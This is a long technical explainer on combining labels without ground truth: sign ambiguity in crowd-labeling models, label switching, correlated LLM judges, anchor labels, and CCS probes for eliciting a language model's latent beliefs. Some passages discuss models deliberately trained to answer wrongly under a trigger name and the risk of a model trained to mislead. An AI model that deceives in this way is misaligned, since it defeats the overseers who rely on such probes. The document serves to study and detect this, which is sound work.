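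The two solutions give every item opposite labels. On balanced data, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the labeler's accuracy. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85 in the first solution and the negatives of these in the second, so a program using the second would label an item false when all three labelers called it true.

Small datasets cause a separate problem, because a correlation measured on 100 items is typically off by about 0.1. If the third correlation came out at 0.15 instead of 0.24, the first labeler's estimated strength would be 1.01, which implies an accuracy above 100%. Fu and colleagues reduce this noise by repeating the calculation with every usable group of three labelers and taking the mean or median.

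### Breaking the tie

A few anchor labels could settle the orientation. Without them, the user has to make an assumption about the labelers or the data.

| Assumption | How it selects a solution | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers beat chance on average | The strengths must have a positive sum | Misled labelers outweigh the good ones |
| One named labeler beats chance | The other signs follow from correlations with that labeler | That labeler does worse than chance, or barely better |
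| The majority vote is mostly right | EM starts from the majority's labels | Most labelers have the same misconception |
| The class shares are known | The solution must match them | The shares are equal, or the user has them backward |

Fu and colleagues use the first assumption in their main algorithm. Suppose two of three labelers misunderstand the question and are right 20% and 30% of the time, while the third is right 90% of the time. Their strengths are −0.6, −0.4 and 0.8, which sum to −0.2. Because the sum is negative, the algorithm picks the wrong solution, which puts their accuracies at 80%, 70% and 10% and makes the only good labeler look like the worst.

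Assuming that *most* labelers beat chance is slightly different from assuming that they beat chance on average. With strengths of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2, the sum is positive, so the average rule chooses correctly. Counting labelers would reverse the result, because two of the three do worse than chance.

If we know that one particular labeler beats chance, we can determine all the signs, since anyone whose answers correlate positively with that labeler's must also beat chance. This works poorly if the chosen labeler is barely better than chance. A labeler with 52% accuracy should agree with the 90% labeler on 51.6% of items. In about a third of 100-item samples, the two would disagree more often than they agree, which would give the better labeler the wrong sign.

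Starting EM from the majority vote works because EM usually converges to a nearby solution. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) bounds the error of this starting point under the Dawid–Skene model. But with the two misled labelers above, the majority is right on only 40% of items, so EM would probably converge to the reversed solution.

If the share of true items is known, a labeler's own answers are enough to determine the labeler's sign. Suppose 90% of the items are true. With "true" scored as +1 and "false" as −1, the correct answers average 0.8. A labeler who is right 90% of the time on both classes says "true" on 82% of items, so their answers average 0.64. Dividing 0.64 by 0.8 gives the strength, 0.8, with the correct sign. A user who wrongly believed that 10% of the items were true would get −0.8. When half the items are true, both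 averages are zero, and Fu and colleagues warn that the method can be very inaccurate near that point.

The division also assumes that labelers have no general preference for one answer. Someone who ignores the items and says "true" at random 82% of the time would also appear to have a strength of 0.8. Fu and colleagues describe another version that combines known class shares with comparisons between three labelers and estimates a separate accuracy for each class. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves an error bound for this approach that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many items.

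### Label switching

Bayesian versions of these models produce many plausible solutions instead of one. They usually rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves from one solution to another and visits each in proportion to its probability. The user then averages over the visits. If the prior treats the classes alike, the two orientations are equally probable, and the procedure can move from one to the other partway through, which statisticians call label switching.

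*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) explains why the problem is mainly Bayesian. Someone who looks for a single best solution can use any of the equivalent ones and reach the same conclusions about the groups, but Bayesian averaging mixes them together. If the procedure spends half its time in each orientation, the first labeler's average accuracy is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The other two labelers' average accuracies and every item's probability of being true are also 0.5, so averaging two informative solutions produces a degenerate one. If the procedure stays in one orientation, the averages look sensible and a user may not notice the risk.

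The usual fix is relabeling, which renames the classes in each sampled solution before averaging. *Hierarchical Bayesian model updating using Dirichlet process mixtures for structural damage localization* (2025) uses an algorithm by Matthew Stephens that averages the samples under their current class names, gives each sample the class names that bring it closest to that average, and repeats until nothing changes. The table shows three samples of the labels for four items.

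| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | True | True | False | False |
| Sample 2 | False | False | True | True |
| Sample 3 | True | True | False | True |
| Share "true" before relabeling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Share "true" after reversing sample 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Relabeling makes the first three items certain and moves item 4 to the other side. The *label.switching* package (2015) offers eight relabeling methods. The simplest is an ordering constraint, such as always giving the larger class the first name, but that rule becomes unreliable when the classes are about the same size. In *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, Zhu and Fan (2014) found that many of the more elaborate methods are too slow for large datasets. All of these methods only make the samples consistent with one another, so the user still has to decide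 which class contains the true items.

A prior that favors accurate labelers can make a set of labels more probable than its reverse. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a prior that amounts to giving each labeler two imaginary correct answers and one imaginary wrong answer. Reversing all the labels then divides their probability by (correct + 1)/(wrong + 1) for each labeler. For the labelers who are right on 90, 80 and 70 of 100 items, the correct labels are about 73 times as probable as their reverse. If they are right on 20, 30 and 90 items, the ratio is 0.94, so the prior barely favors either set of labels.

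### When every worker gives the same answer

Hu and colleagues wanted to adjust crowd workers' pay according to the estimated quality of their labels. They tested existing estimation methods on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, replacing some of the real labels with random ones. EM and another common method, variational inference, overestimated the accuracy of the combined labels by as much as 0.45. That accuracy ranged only from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1.

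Their own Bayesian method had much less bias, but it can still overestimate accuracy when reports are constant. If every worker gives the same answer to all M tasks, the method estimates each worker's accuracy as (M + 2)/(M + 3) and the proportion of tasks for which that answer is correct as (M + 1)/(M + 2). With 100 tasks, both are about 99%. Perfect workers would produce the same reports if that answer were correct for every task, so the model cannot distinguish them from workers who give it regardless of the task.

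The three-labeler formula has the same weakness. If every labeler always says "true", all the average products are 1, so the formula estimates every strength as 1. Subtracting the product of the two labelers' average answers from each average product would leave zero, and the formula would give no estimate. This correction resembles the subtraction of agreement on unrelated items in peer prediction.

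Hu and colleagues added a warning signal:

average of log(estimated accuracy) over the workers + log(larger class share)

When this signal reaches log((M + 1)/(M + 3)), an alarm goes off and the program sets all the workers' scores to zero so that they don't profit from giving constant answers. For M = 100 tasks, the threshold is −0.020. The three labelers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on balanced data would produce a signal of about −0.92, which is too low to cause a false alarm.

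However, the threshold equals the signal's value when all reports are identical. If ten workers labeled 100 tasks and one of them gave a single different answer, the signal would fall to −0.021 and the alarm would not trigger. A lower threshold would catch this case, but it could also penalize honest workers on data such as command sequences that are 99% safe. Workers who coordinated on an irrelevant feature shared by half the items would avoid detection at either threshold. They would also appear about 99% accurate, but the equal class shares would lower the signal to about −0.70.

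### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask several language models to judge the same answers and then combine the verdicts. Similar training data can lead these judges to make the same mistakes, which violates the independence assumption. Suppose one labeler is an expert with 90% accuracy and the other two are copies of a model with 60% accuracy. The copies have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0.16 with the expert. The three-labeler formula then gives the copies a strength of 1 and the expert 0.16. The copies appear perfect and the expert appears 58% accurate, even though all three labelers beat chance and the orientation is correct.

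Adding more judges may not help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making errors on a fixed share of items however many judges there are, even if each judge beats chance. Their conditions allow the following case, in which half the items are truly "yes" and the panel is very large:

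- On three quarters of the "yes" items, 90% of the judges say "yes".
- On the other "yes" items, a shared mistake leads 90% of the judges to say "no".
- On every "no" item, 70% of the judges say "no".

Each judge is right 70% of the time on each class. A method that assumes independence follows the majority and gets 12.5% of items wrong. The best rule makes almost no errors, because it answers "yes" when 90% of the judges agree on either answer and "no" when 70% of them say "no".

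Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to test models that allow for such dependence. They fitted these models without correct labels and measured accuracy on three tasks.

| Task | Majority vote (%) | Weighted vote assuming independence (%) | Dependence modeled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80 | 82 | 90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 79 |
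| Is a summary correct? | 60 | 61 | 68 |

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats shared errors as the result of hidden influences, such as a common preference for long answers. Its method separates these influences from quality, but the user then has to decide which hidden factor is quality, in addition to which end of it is good. By default, the method assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest variation shared by the judges. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings where that assumption may not hold.

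They tested 11 to 20 judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The last column is for CARE-Tensor, one of two versions of their method.

| Dataset | Majority vote (%) | Dawid–Skene (%) | CARE-Tensor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 55.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
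| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 81.4 |

The Dawid–Skene model was more accurate than the majority vote on three datasets and less accurate on the other three, by about 15 percentage points on the two PKU datasets. Reversing the majority's labels would have given about 30% accuracy on those two, so the model must have grouped the items differently, plausibly because the labelers shared errors.

The number of items also affects how well these methods work. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model has an error table of 25 cells for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the table with five numbers per judge: a sensitivity to quality and four thresholds between ratings. It assumes that no judge prefers worse answers, so it requires every sensitivity to be positive, which fixes the orientation. With five judges and 1,600 news summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.555 for Dawid–Skene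 and 0.556 for AGORA. With only 50 summaries, the figures were 0.529 and 0.550, compared with 0.526 for a plain average of the judges' ratings.

Ahn also found a way to predict, without human labels, when weighting judges will be worthwhile. He calculates each judge's average correlation with the others and measures how much these averages vary across the panel. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's advantage over the plain average tended to increase with this variation, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.61 on two datasets. The variation measures how uneven the agreement is, so it would not detect a mistake that all the judges share.

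A model's uncertainty can't show whether true and false have been exchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested several ways to flag doubtful verdicts, including the entropy of a Dawid–Skene model's labels. Exchanging the two classes turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.1, which has the same entropy.

Their own risk score also measures whether swapping the order of the answers or altering the grading instructions changes the verdicts. It identified the panel's errors better than Dawid–Skene entropy on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, its AUROC was 0.794, against 0.730 for Dawid–Skene entropy. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of a 17-judge panel was wrong on 34% of items. Among the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it was still wrong on about 20%.

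## Deciding which side means true, with few labels or none

Models of crowd labeling often assume that labelers do better than chance on average, which determines which side means true. A user who can get a few anchor labels doesn't need that assumption, and can calculate how often a choice based on those labels will be wrong.

### How often a few anchors choose the wrong side

Suppose a program has split a dataset in two, and the split matches the truth on a share a of the items once someone has named the sides correctly. The user draws k items at random, finds their true labels and chooses the orientation that agrees with most of them. For odd k, the probability of choosing wrongly is

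Σ from j = 0 to (k − 1)/2 of C(k, j) aʲ(1 − a)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k.

| Accuracy of the split | 1 anchor | 3 anchors | 5 anchors | 11 anchors | 25 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

A second anchor leaves the overall error rate unchanged, because the user has to toss a coin if it disagrees with the first. The same is true of a fourth anchor after three.

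For any k, the error rate is at most (2√(a(1 − a)))ᵏ, which is in turn at most exp(−2k(a − ½)²). To get the error rate below δ, it is therefore enough to have

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(a − ½)²)

For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 15 anchors at 90% accuracy and 231 at 60%. The exact numbers are smaller, 5 and about 130, but the formula shows that halving the distance between the split's accuracy and 50% quadruples the number of anchors needed.

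These figures hold only if the anchor labels are correct. If 10% of them are wrong, a split with 90% accuracy agrees with only 82% of the anchors, and the error rate with five anchors rises from 0.9% to 4.4%.

### More than two clusters

With K clusters and K classes, the user has to match every cluster to a class, and random anchors may miss some of the clusters. If the clusters are equally large, drawing at least one item from each takes K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) random labels on average, which is 29 labels for ten clusters and 519 for a hundred. The user can stop once only one cluster is unlabeled, because it must belong to the remaining class. That takes about 19 labels for ten clusters and 419 for a hundred. Smaller clusters take longer to reach, and reaching one with 1% of the items takes 100 random labels on average.

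Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that a number of labels proportional to K log K is enough even when the clusters match the classes imperfectly. If each cluster takes the most common label among its anchors, the whole assignment is correct with probability at least

1 − 2K² exp(−2Δ²m/9)

Here m is the smallest number of anchors in any cluster, and Δ is the smallest margin in any cluster between the shares of the correct class and the next most common class. The bound is very conservative. For two clusters that are each 90% pure, it requires 36 anchors per cluster to guarantee a 95% chance of success, although the exact calculation gives a higher chance with five anchors in total.

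Choosing which items to label takes fewer labels than drawing them at random. With ten clusters that are 90% pure and five anchors from each, the chance that a majority vote mislabels any cluster is at most 10 × 0.86%, or about 9%. Dan and colleagues also tested a maximum-likelihood method that accounts for how strongly each anchor belongs to its cluster. It did much better than the majority vote when the clusters overlapped.

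### Castelli and Cover's result

The error rate falls exponentially with the number of anchors, and this is the basis of a well-known result by Castelli and Cover from the 1990s. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state it as follows. With u unlabeled and l labeled items, a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by

O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l)), where D = −ln(2√(η(1 − η)) ∫√(p₁(x)p₂(x)) dx)

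The two classes have distributions p₁ and p₂, and η is the share of items in the first class. The integral measures how much the classes overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

If the classes are equally common and the user sees only which side of a split each item falls on, the expression inside the logarithm is 2√(a(1 − a)), as in the bound for anchors. At 90% accuracy, it equals 0.6. Labeled items are exponentially more valuable in the sense that, at this accuracy, going from 10 of them to 20 divides the second term by about 165, while doubling the number of unlabeled items only halves the first.

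The result depends on strong assumptions:

- There are exactly two classes.
- The unlabeled data consist of two components, and each component is exactly one class.
- The user already knows the distribution of each component, and needs the data only to estimate their shares and find out which class is which.
- Unlabeled items greatly outnumber labeled ones, with u growing faster than the cube of l.

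Sinha and Belkin studied the case where the components only approximate the classes. The error still falls exponentially at first, but only until the excess error is about as large as the mismatch between the components and the classes. After that, more labels help only if the user trains a new classifier on them, and the error then falls at a rate of about 1/√l with l labels. A few anchors can be enough to name the two sides of a split, but they can't move the boundary between them.

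### Orienting a split is easier than checking it

A majority of anchors always selects an orientation, even for a split that has nothing to do with truth. With five anchors, a random split agrees with at least four or disagrees with at least four 37.5% of the time, so a count that lopsided is poor evidence that the split is related to truth.

A user could distinguish a split with 80% accuracy from a random one by drawing 35 anchors and accepting the split if it agrees with at least 24 or at most 11 of them. A random split passes this test about 4% of the time, and a split with 80% accuracy fails it about 3% of the time. The same anchors also determine which side means true, though seven would be enough for that alone with a 3% error rate. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% with similar error rates takes about 320 anchors.

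The test works only if half of the anchors are true and half are false. Suppose instead that 90% of the anchors are true and a program puts 90% of them on one side at random. The split will match the true and false labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the anchors, so a worthless split would look about 80% accurate.

Choosing among several candidate splits takes still more anchors. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes one after another, each with a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy decreased only slightly over 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, the first probe reached 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimates that identifying the model's beliefs takes at least 20 bits of information, compared with one bit for deciding which side of a split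 means true.

One of the CCS researchers replied that the directions would be equivalent for practical purposes if they all sorted statements into the same two groups. If they don't, the user has to account for the chance that one of many bad candidates fits the anchors by luck. Finding one split with 80% accuracy among 20 candidates, each with two orientations, takes about 55 anchors instead of 35.

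### Joining statements from opposite sides

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to decide, without labels, which side of a split means true. The method starts with two statements from opposite sides, such as "Paris is in France" and "Cows lay eggs". If the split follows truth, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The user runs the probe on the joined statements, and the side where it puts the "and" statement is the false side.

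This works because "and" does not have flip symmetry. If true and false change places everywhere, "and" turns into "or".

The method tolerates mistakes in the original split. If the split is right 90% of the time on each side, the "and" statement is false in 91% of pairs. The less certain assumptions are that the model works out whether a joined statement is true and that the probe can read the result. If the probe puts most long sentences on one side, it will make the same mistake on pair after pair, and testing more pairs won't help. Comparing the "and" and "or" versions of each pair would reduce this problem, since they are about equally long.

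The comparison could also expose some probes that split statements on the wrong feature. A probe that separates statements that mention an animal from those that don't should put both joined versions on the same side, because both mention an animal. But a probe that follows someone's opinions could pass, because a person who believes only one of the two statements will also reject the "and" version and accept the "or" version.

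Burns and colleagues describe the method as possible "in principle" and report no experiment with it.

### Using class shares or the model's own answers

If the user knows that most items are true, the larger side should be the true one. This is reliable when the imbalance is large, but errors in the split can hide a small imbalance. Suppose 60% of items are true and the split is right 80% of the time on both classes. The true side then contains 56% of the items on average, and in a sample of 100 it is the smaller side about 10% of the time.

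This approach also conflicts with some ways of preventing constant labelings. Methods that force the two sides to be equally large remove the size difference it relies on, and the mean subtraction in CCS weakens the truth feature on unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues did not test whether the sizes of the two sides would have given the right orientation on their unbalanced datasets.

A user can also compare the split with the model's own answers and choose the orientation that agrees with them more often. These answers need no human labeling, so the user can collect one for every item. If the split is right on a share a of the items, the model is right on a share b, and their mistakes are independent, the two agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the items.

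The table applies this to two of the models Burns and colleagues tested, treating each model's average accuracy as if it came from a single test set of 400 items.

| Model | CCS accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers | Expected agreement | Chance of the wrong orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 80.4% | 69.5% | almost zero |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 56.0% | 51.4% | about 29% |

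The method is thus least reliable where the model's own answers are poor, which is where a probe would be most useful. Using only the model's most confident answers can improve it. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the most confident quarter of a model's answers was much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca.

If the model is wrong more often than right, more answers only make the wrong orientation more certain. The model could be wrong this often on questions about a common misconception, or if it was trained to mislead.

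Internal coherence maximization and bootstrapping rely on the model's prior less explicitly, through its understanding of the word "True". The search's recovery from wrong starting labels is only weak evidence that this works, because of the leak on TruthfulQA. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping on their mixture of math solutions and political statements ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The model's prior did determine which side was labeled true there, although neither side was objectively true.

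### Reporting the better of two orientations

Many evaluations score both orientations of a classifier and report the better one. This uses the test labels and raises the score even if the classifier guesses at random. On n test items, the better orientation of a random classifier has an average accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.4/√n, which is 58% for 25 items, 54% for 100 and 52% for 400.

The benefit is much larger for a probe that is related to the truth but could point either way. Roger found that random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average would have been 50% without the choice of orientation. The extra 25 points came from that choice, which uses a single bit of information about the test labels. Roger recommends comparing new methods with random probes instead of a 50% baseline. Replying to Roger's post, the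 CCS researcher said that going from 75% to 95% still cut errors fivefold.

The reported accuracy can also be much higher than what a user would get. CCS averaged 71.2% in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. If a single split had that accuracy and the user oriented it with one anchor, the expected accuracy would be 59%, because the user would choose the wrong side 28.8% of the time. With five anchors, the expected accuracy would be 65%.

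Burns and colleagues chose the orientation separately for each test set, so their results also don't show whether a probe keeps its orientation on a new task. If a probe's true and false sides swapped on another dataset, its measured accuracy would not have dropped.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this in their main tests by choosing each probe's orientation with labels from its training data and keeping that orientation on the new data. They did the same for their random probes, so the comparison was fair.

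### Anchors from easier tasks

If nobody can answer the hard questions, the anchors have to come from easier ones. Mallen and colleagues tested this with language models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained and oriented probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob.

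The floor for comparison was a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers (AUROC 0.53), and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). CCS recovered 54% of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.71, and the best supervised probe recovered 75%. If the orientation of CCS had often reversed between easy and hard questions, its average AUROC would have been close to 0.5 or below it.

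CCS's share of the gap fell to 15% when it trained on all the questions, including the hard ones, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which side meant true. The hard questions made CCS worse in this test, although the main attraction of a label-free method is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

Canavan and colleagues made the step from easy to hard much larger. Their easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the hard tasks included math problems and political claims. They used the easy labels in three ways:

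- They trained a probe on the easy labels alone.
- They trained a probe on a weighted sum of the supervised loss on the easy task and the CCS loss on the hard one.
- They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or principal components, and gave more weight to those that did well on the easy task.

The easy labels determine the orientation in the first two methods. In the third, the weights are proportional to exp(AUROC/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counts about 3,000 times as much as one with 0.1. The second probe would be just as informative if reversed, but the formula gives it almost no weight.

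None of these methods was reliable when the data contained a prominent feature other than truth. In one test, each math problem came with two solutions, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three features.

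On the public statements, only the labels from ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness at least as closely as political leaning. The ensembles did not help on the online comments, where their labels followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

The easy labels could not have trained a probe to ignore political leaning, because statements about numbers have none. A probe can fit all of those labels and still respond to political leaning in data that include it.

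### When truth and opinion agree on every anchor

Farquhar and colleagues built a case in which anchors could easily mislead. Their prompts included a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers incorrectly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the CCS probes learned the feature behind Alice's answers about companies instead of the truth.

Alice's answers are always correct on topics other than companies, so a probe that follows Alice and one that follows the truth would get identical scores on anchors from those topics, however many the user collected. The probe that follows Alice would appear to be oriented correctly but would give wrong answers about companies.

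Only anchors on which the truth and the opinion differ can separate the two. If they differ on 5% of items, 59 random anchors are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such item. One is rarely enough, because probes make ordinary mistakes. If a probe matches either the truth or the opinion 90% of the time, five such items would identify which one it matches with an error rate of 0.9%, just as five ordinary anchors orient a split. Finding five by random sampling would take 100 anchors on average, so it is much more efficient to look for them deliberately.

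People who label anchors may share the opinion in question. If so, they will record it as true on the items where it is wrong, and the anchors will favor the wrong probe. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple label-free methods may fail for a similar reason when a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. Useful anchors therefore have to come from questions that people once got wrong and have since settled by means such as measurement or proof. Even these anchors can rule out only beliefs that someone has already found to be mistaken.

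## Testing whether a result is stable and not trivial

A correctly oriented labeling may still be an accident of one run. Repeating the search can reveal this, but it can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, so an acceptance test needs other comparisons too. The following procedure uses no correct labels until the last step:

1. Score known bad answers under the objective. Reject or repair an objective that prefers them to the labeling under test.
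2. Run the method with at least 30 seeds and keep every result.
3. Give all the runs the same orientation. Then measure how often each pair of runs agrees, what share of items each run labels "true", and how many distinct solutions there are.
4. Repeat with reworded prompts and different samples of the data.
5. Compare the result with random probes and with the top principal component.
6. Label a few of the items on which the remaining solutions disagree.

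Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

### Scoring the known bad answers

| Answer to score | Acceptable result | Meaning of any other result |
|---|---|---|
| All "true" or all "false" | Worse than the labeling under test | A more thorough search could collapse |
| One half for every item | Worse | Training could settle on a probability that contains no information |
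| Random labels with the same share of "true" | Worse | The score does not depend on what the items say |
| The labeling reversed | Equal or worse | The objective prefers the opposite orientation |

A tie with the reversed labeling only means that the objective has flip symmetry, which is not a reason to reject it.

The score used in internal coherence maximization (ICM) can fail the first test, so the search must also enforce a rule that forbids constant labelings.

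The loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) passes the tests for giving every statement the same label and for giving every statement a probability of one half. It fails the test for random answers because they can also reach zero loss.

A fairer test is to score the probe on questions it was not trained on. Suppose a probe has memorized random answers, and on new questions its two outputs for each pair are unrelated and close to 0 or 1. A quarter of the pairs get (0, 0), with a loss of 1, and a quarter get (1, 1), with a loss of 2. The rest have no loss, so the average is 0.75, far worse than the 0.2 a probe would get by always outputting 0.4.

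Real CCS probes can fail this comparison too. Roger found in 2023 that the probes' loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, although their answers were still mostly correct. One of the CCS researchers replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that people using a method that needs no labels can always train on the questions they care about. A high loss on new questions therefore suggests that the probe has overfitted, but its answers may still be correct.

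### How many runs are enough

If a method collapses in 10% of runs, the chance that ten runs show no collapse is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After n runs without a collapse, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Runs | Chance of seeing no collapse if the true rate is 10% | Highest rate compatible with no collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
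| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 300 | almost zero | 1.0% |

If none of thirty runs collapses, the collapse rate could still be as high as about 10%. None of ten runs collapsed after Sun and colleagues repaired their embedding model, but that result alone is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 26%.

The same calculation applies to any rare result. If 5% of runs find a second solution, a set of ten runs will miss it 60% of the time, and a set of 50 will miss it 8% of the time. These figures hold only for the dataset and settings tested, because new data could have a different collapse rate.

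### Choosing the run with the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times from random starting directions and kept the run with the lowest loss. Mallen and colleagues also used ten restarts, which they call best practice because the CCS loss is non-convex, so training can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts. If one run ends with a loss of 0.2 and another with 0.01, the first probably got stuck, and it is reasonable to discard it.

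Picking the run with the lowest loss doesn't help to choose between solutions with the same loss, and by the equal-loss theorems, such solutions exist for any set of answers. Suppose half of the runs find the truth and half find a character's opinion, with the same spread of final losses in both groups. The run with the lowest loss is then equally likely to come from either group, so picking the best of ten runs is no more likely to find the truth than doing a single run.

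If the opinion has a slightly lower loss than the truth, adding runs makes the rule less likely to select the truth. With ten runs, it selects the truth only if all ten found it, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Keeping a single run also discards the evidence that there were two solutions. Farquhar and colleagues instead reported all their seeds, because they wanted to know how robust the methods were.

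### What 50 seeds showed

Farquhar and colleagues trained each probe on all the data at once, so CCS runs on the same prompts differed only in the random starting values of the probe's weights. They also ran principal components and k-means clustering with 50 seeds each. The table shows the results for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Change to the prompt | CCS | Principal components and k-means |
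|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to movie reviews | Two groups, with many runs following the added word perfectly | Followed the added word |
| A character, Alice, states a random opinion of each review | One group, which followed Alice | Followed Alice |
| Alice answers wrongly when a text is about a company | Two groups on company texts, with almost half of the runs following Alice | Mostly gave the correct topic |

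The simpler methods were more stable, but on the movie reviews they reliably found the wrong feature.

CCS runs also split into two groups when Farquhar and colleagues added the random words to texts with two possible topics, with some runs finding the topic and others the added word. Principal components and k-means identified the topic well. The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, less than they affected Chinchilla, but some CCS runs on T5-FLAN-XXL still found the added word.

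Probes can also learn an unintended feature without any misleading text. With T5-11B, a related model without the instruction training, CCS was much more accurate on texts about companies than on texts about other topics, where its accuracy was about 60%. The gap appeared whether or not the prompt described Alice as avoiding companies. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the probe had mostly learned to distinguish texts about companies from other texts.

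### Aligning and comparing the runs

Two runs may find the same split in opposite orientations, so the user has to align them before measuring agreement. When Canavan and colleagues combine probes, they add them one at a time and reverse a new probe unless it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the training items. This gives the runs a common orientation, though it may still be the wrong one.

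Alignment makes unrelated runs look slightly similar. On 100 balanced items, two random labelings agree on an average of 54% after the user has reversed one where necessary. Unequal label shares have a much larger effect. If each of two runs labels a random 95% of items "true", they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

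If these two runs agreed on 95% of items, their kappa would be only 0.47. Kappa is undefined for two identical constant labelings, because their observed and expected agreement are both 100%. This is one reason to report the share of each label alongside agreement.

The average agreement between runs doesn't show whether they found one solution or two. Suppose 25 runs find one solution and 25 find an unrelated one, with 98% agreement within each group and 50% between them. The average over all pairs is 74%. It would be about the same if all 50 runs found one solution but each made independent errors on 16% of the items. A histogram of the pairwise agreements would distinguish the two cases, because only the first has separate peaks near 50% and 98%.

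The user can then group runs that agree on nearly everything and count the groups. It also helps to read the items on which the groups disagree. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, half of the texts were about companies. If both groups had been perfectly consistent, they would have disagreed on every company text and agreed on all the rest, for an overall agreement of 50%. Alignment can't determine which orientation matches here, but the list of disagreements would make the pattern obvious.

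Disagreement between runs also puts an upper limit on their accuracy, which can be calculated without ground-truth labels. When two runs disagree on whether an item is true or false, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share g of the items, their average accuracy is therefore at most (1 + g)/2. With 70% agreement, the average can't exceed 85%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since two runs that agree on everything can both be wrong on everything.

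Training with several random seeds can miss solutions that are harder to reach. Roger trained CCS with ten seeds per dataset and found roughly the same direction each time, at least where the probes were accurate. He regarded a cosine similarity of 0.4 as high, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. But when he searched for perpendicular directions, he found at least 20 with similar accuracy.

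Probes with different directions can still give mostly the same answers. If Roger's first two probes for UnifiedQA, with accuracies of 92% and 91%, were tested on the same questions, they must have agreed on at least 83% of them. Anyone who repeats this test should therefore compare the probes' answers as well as their directions.

### Changing the prompts and the data

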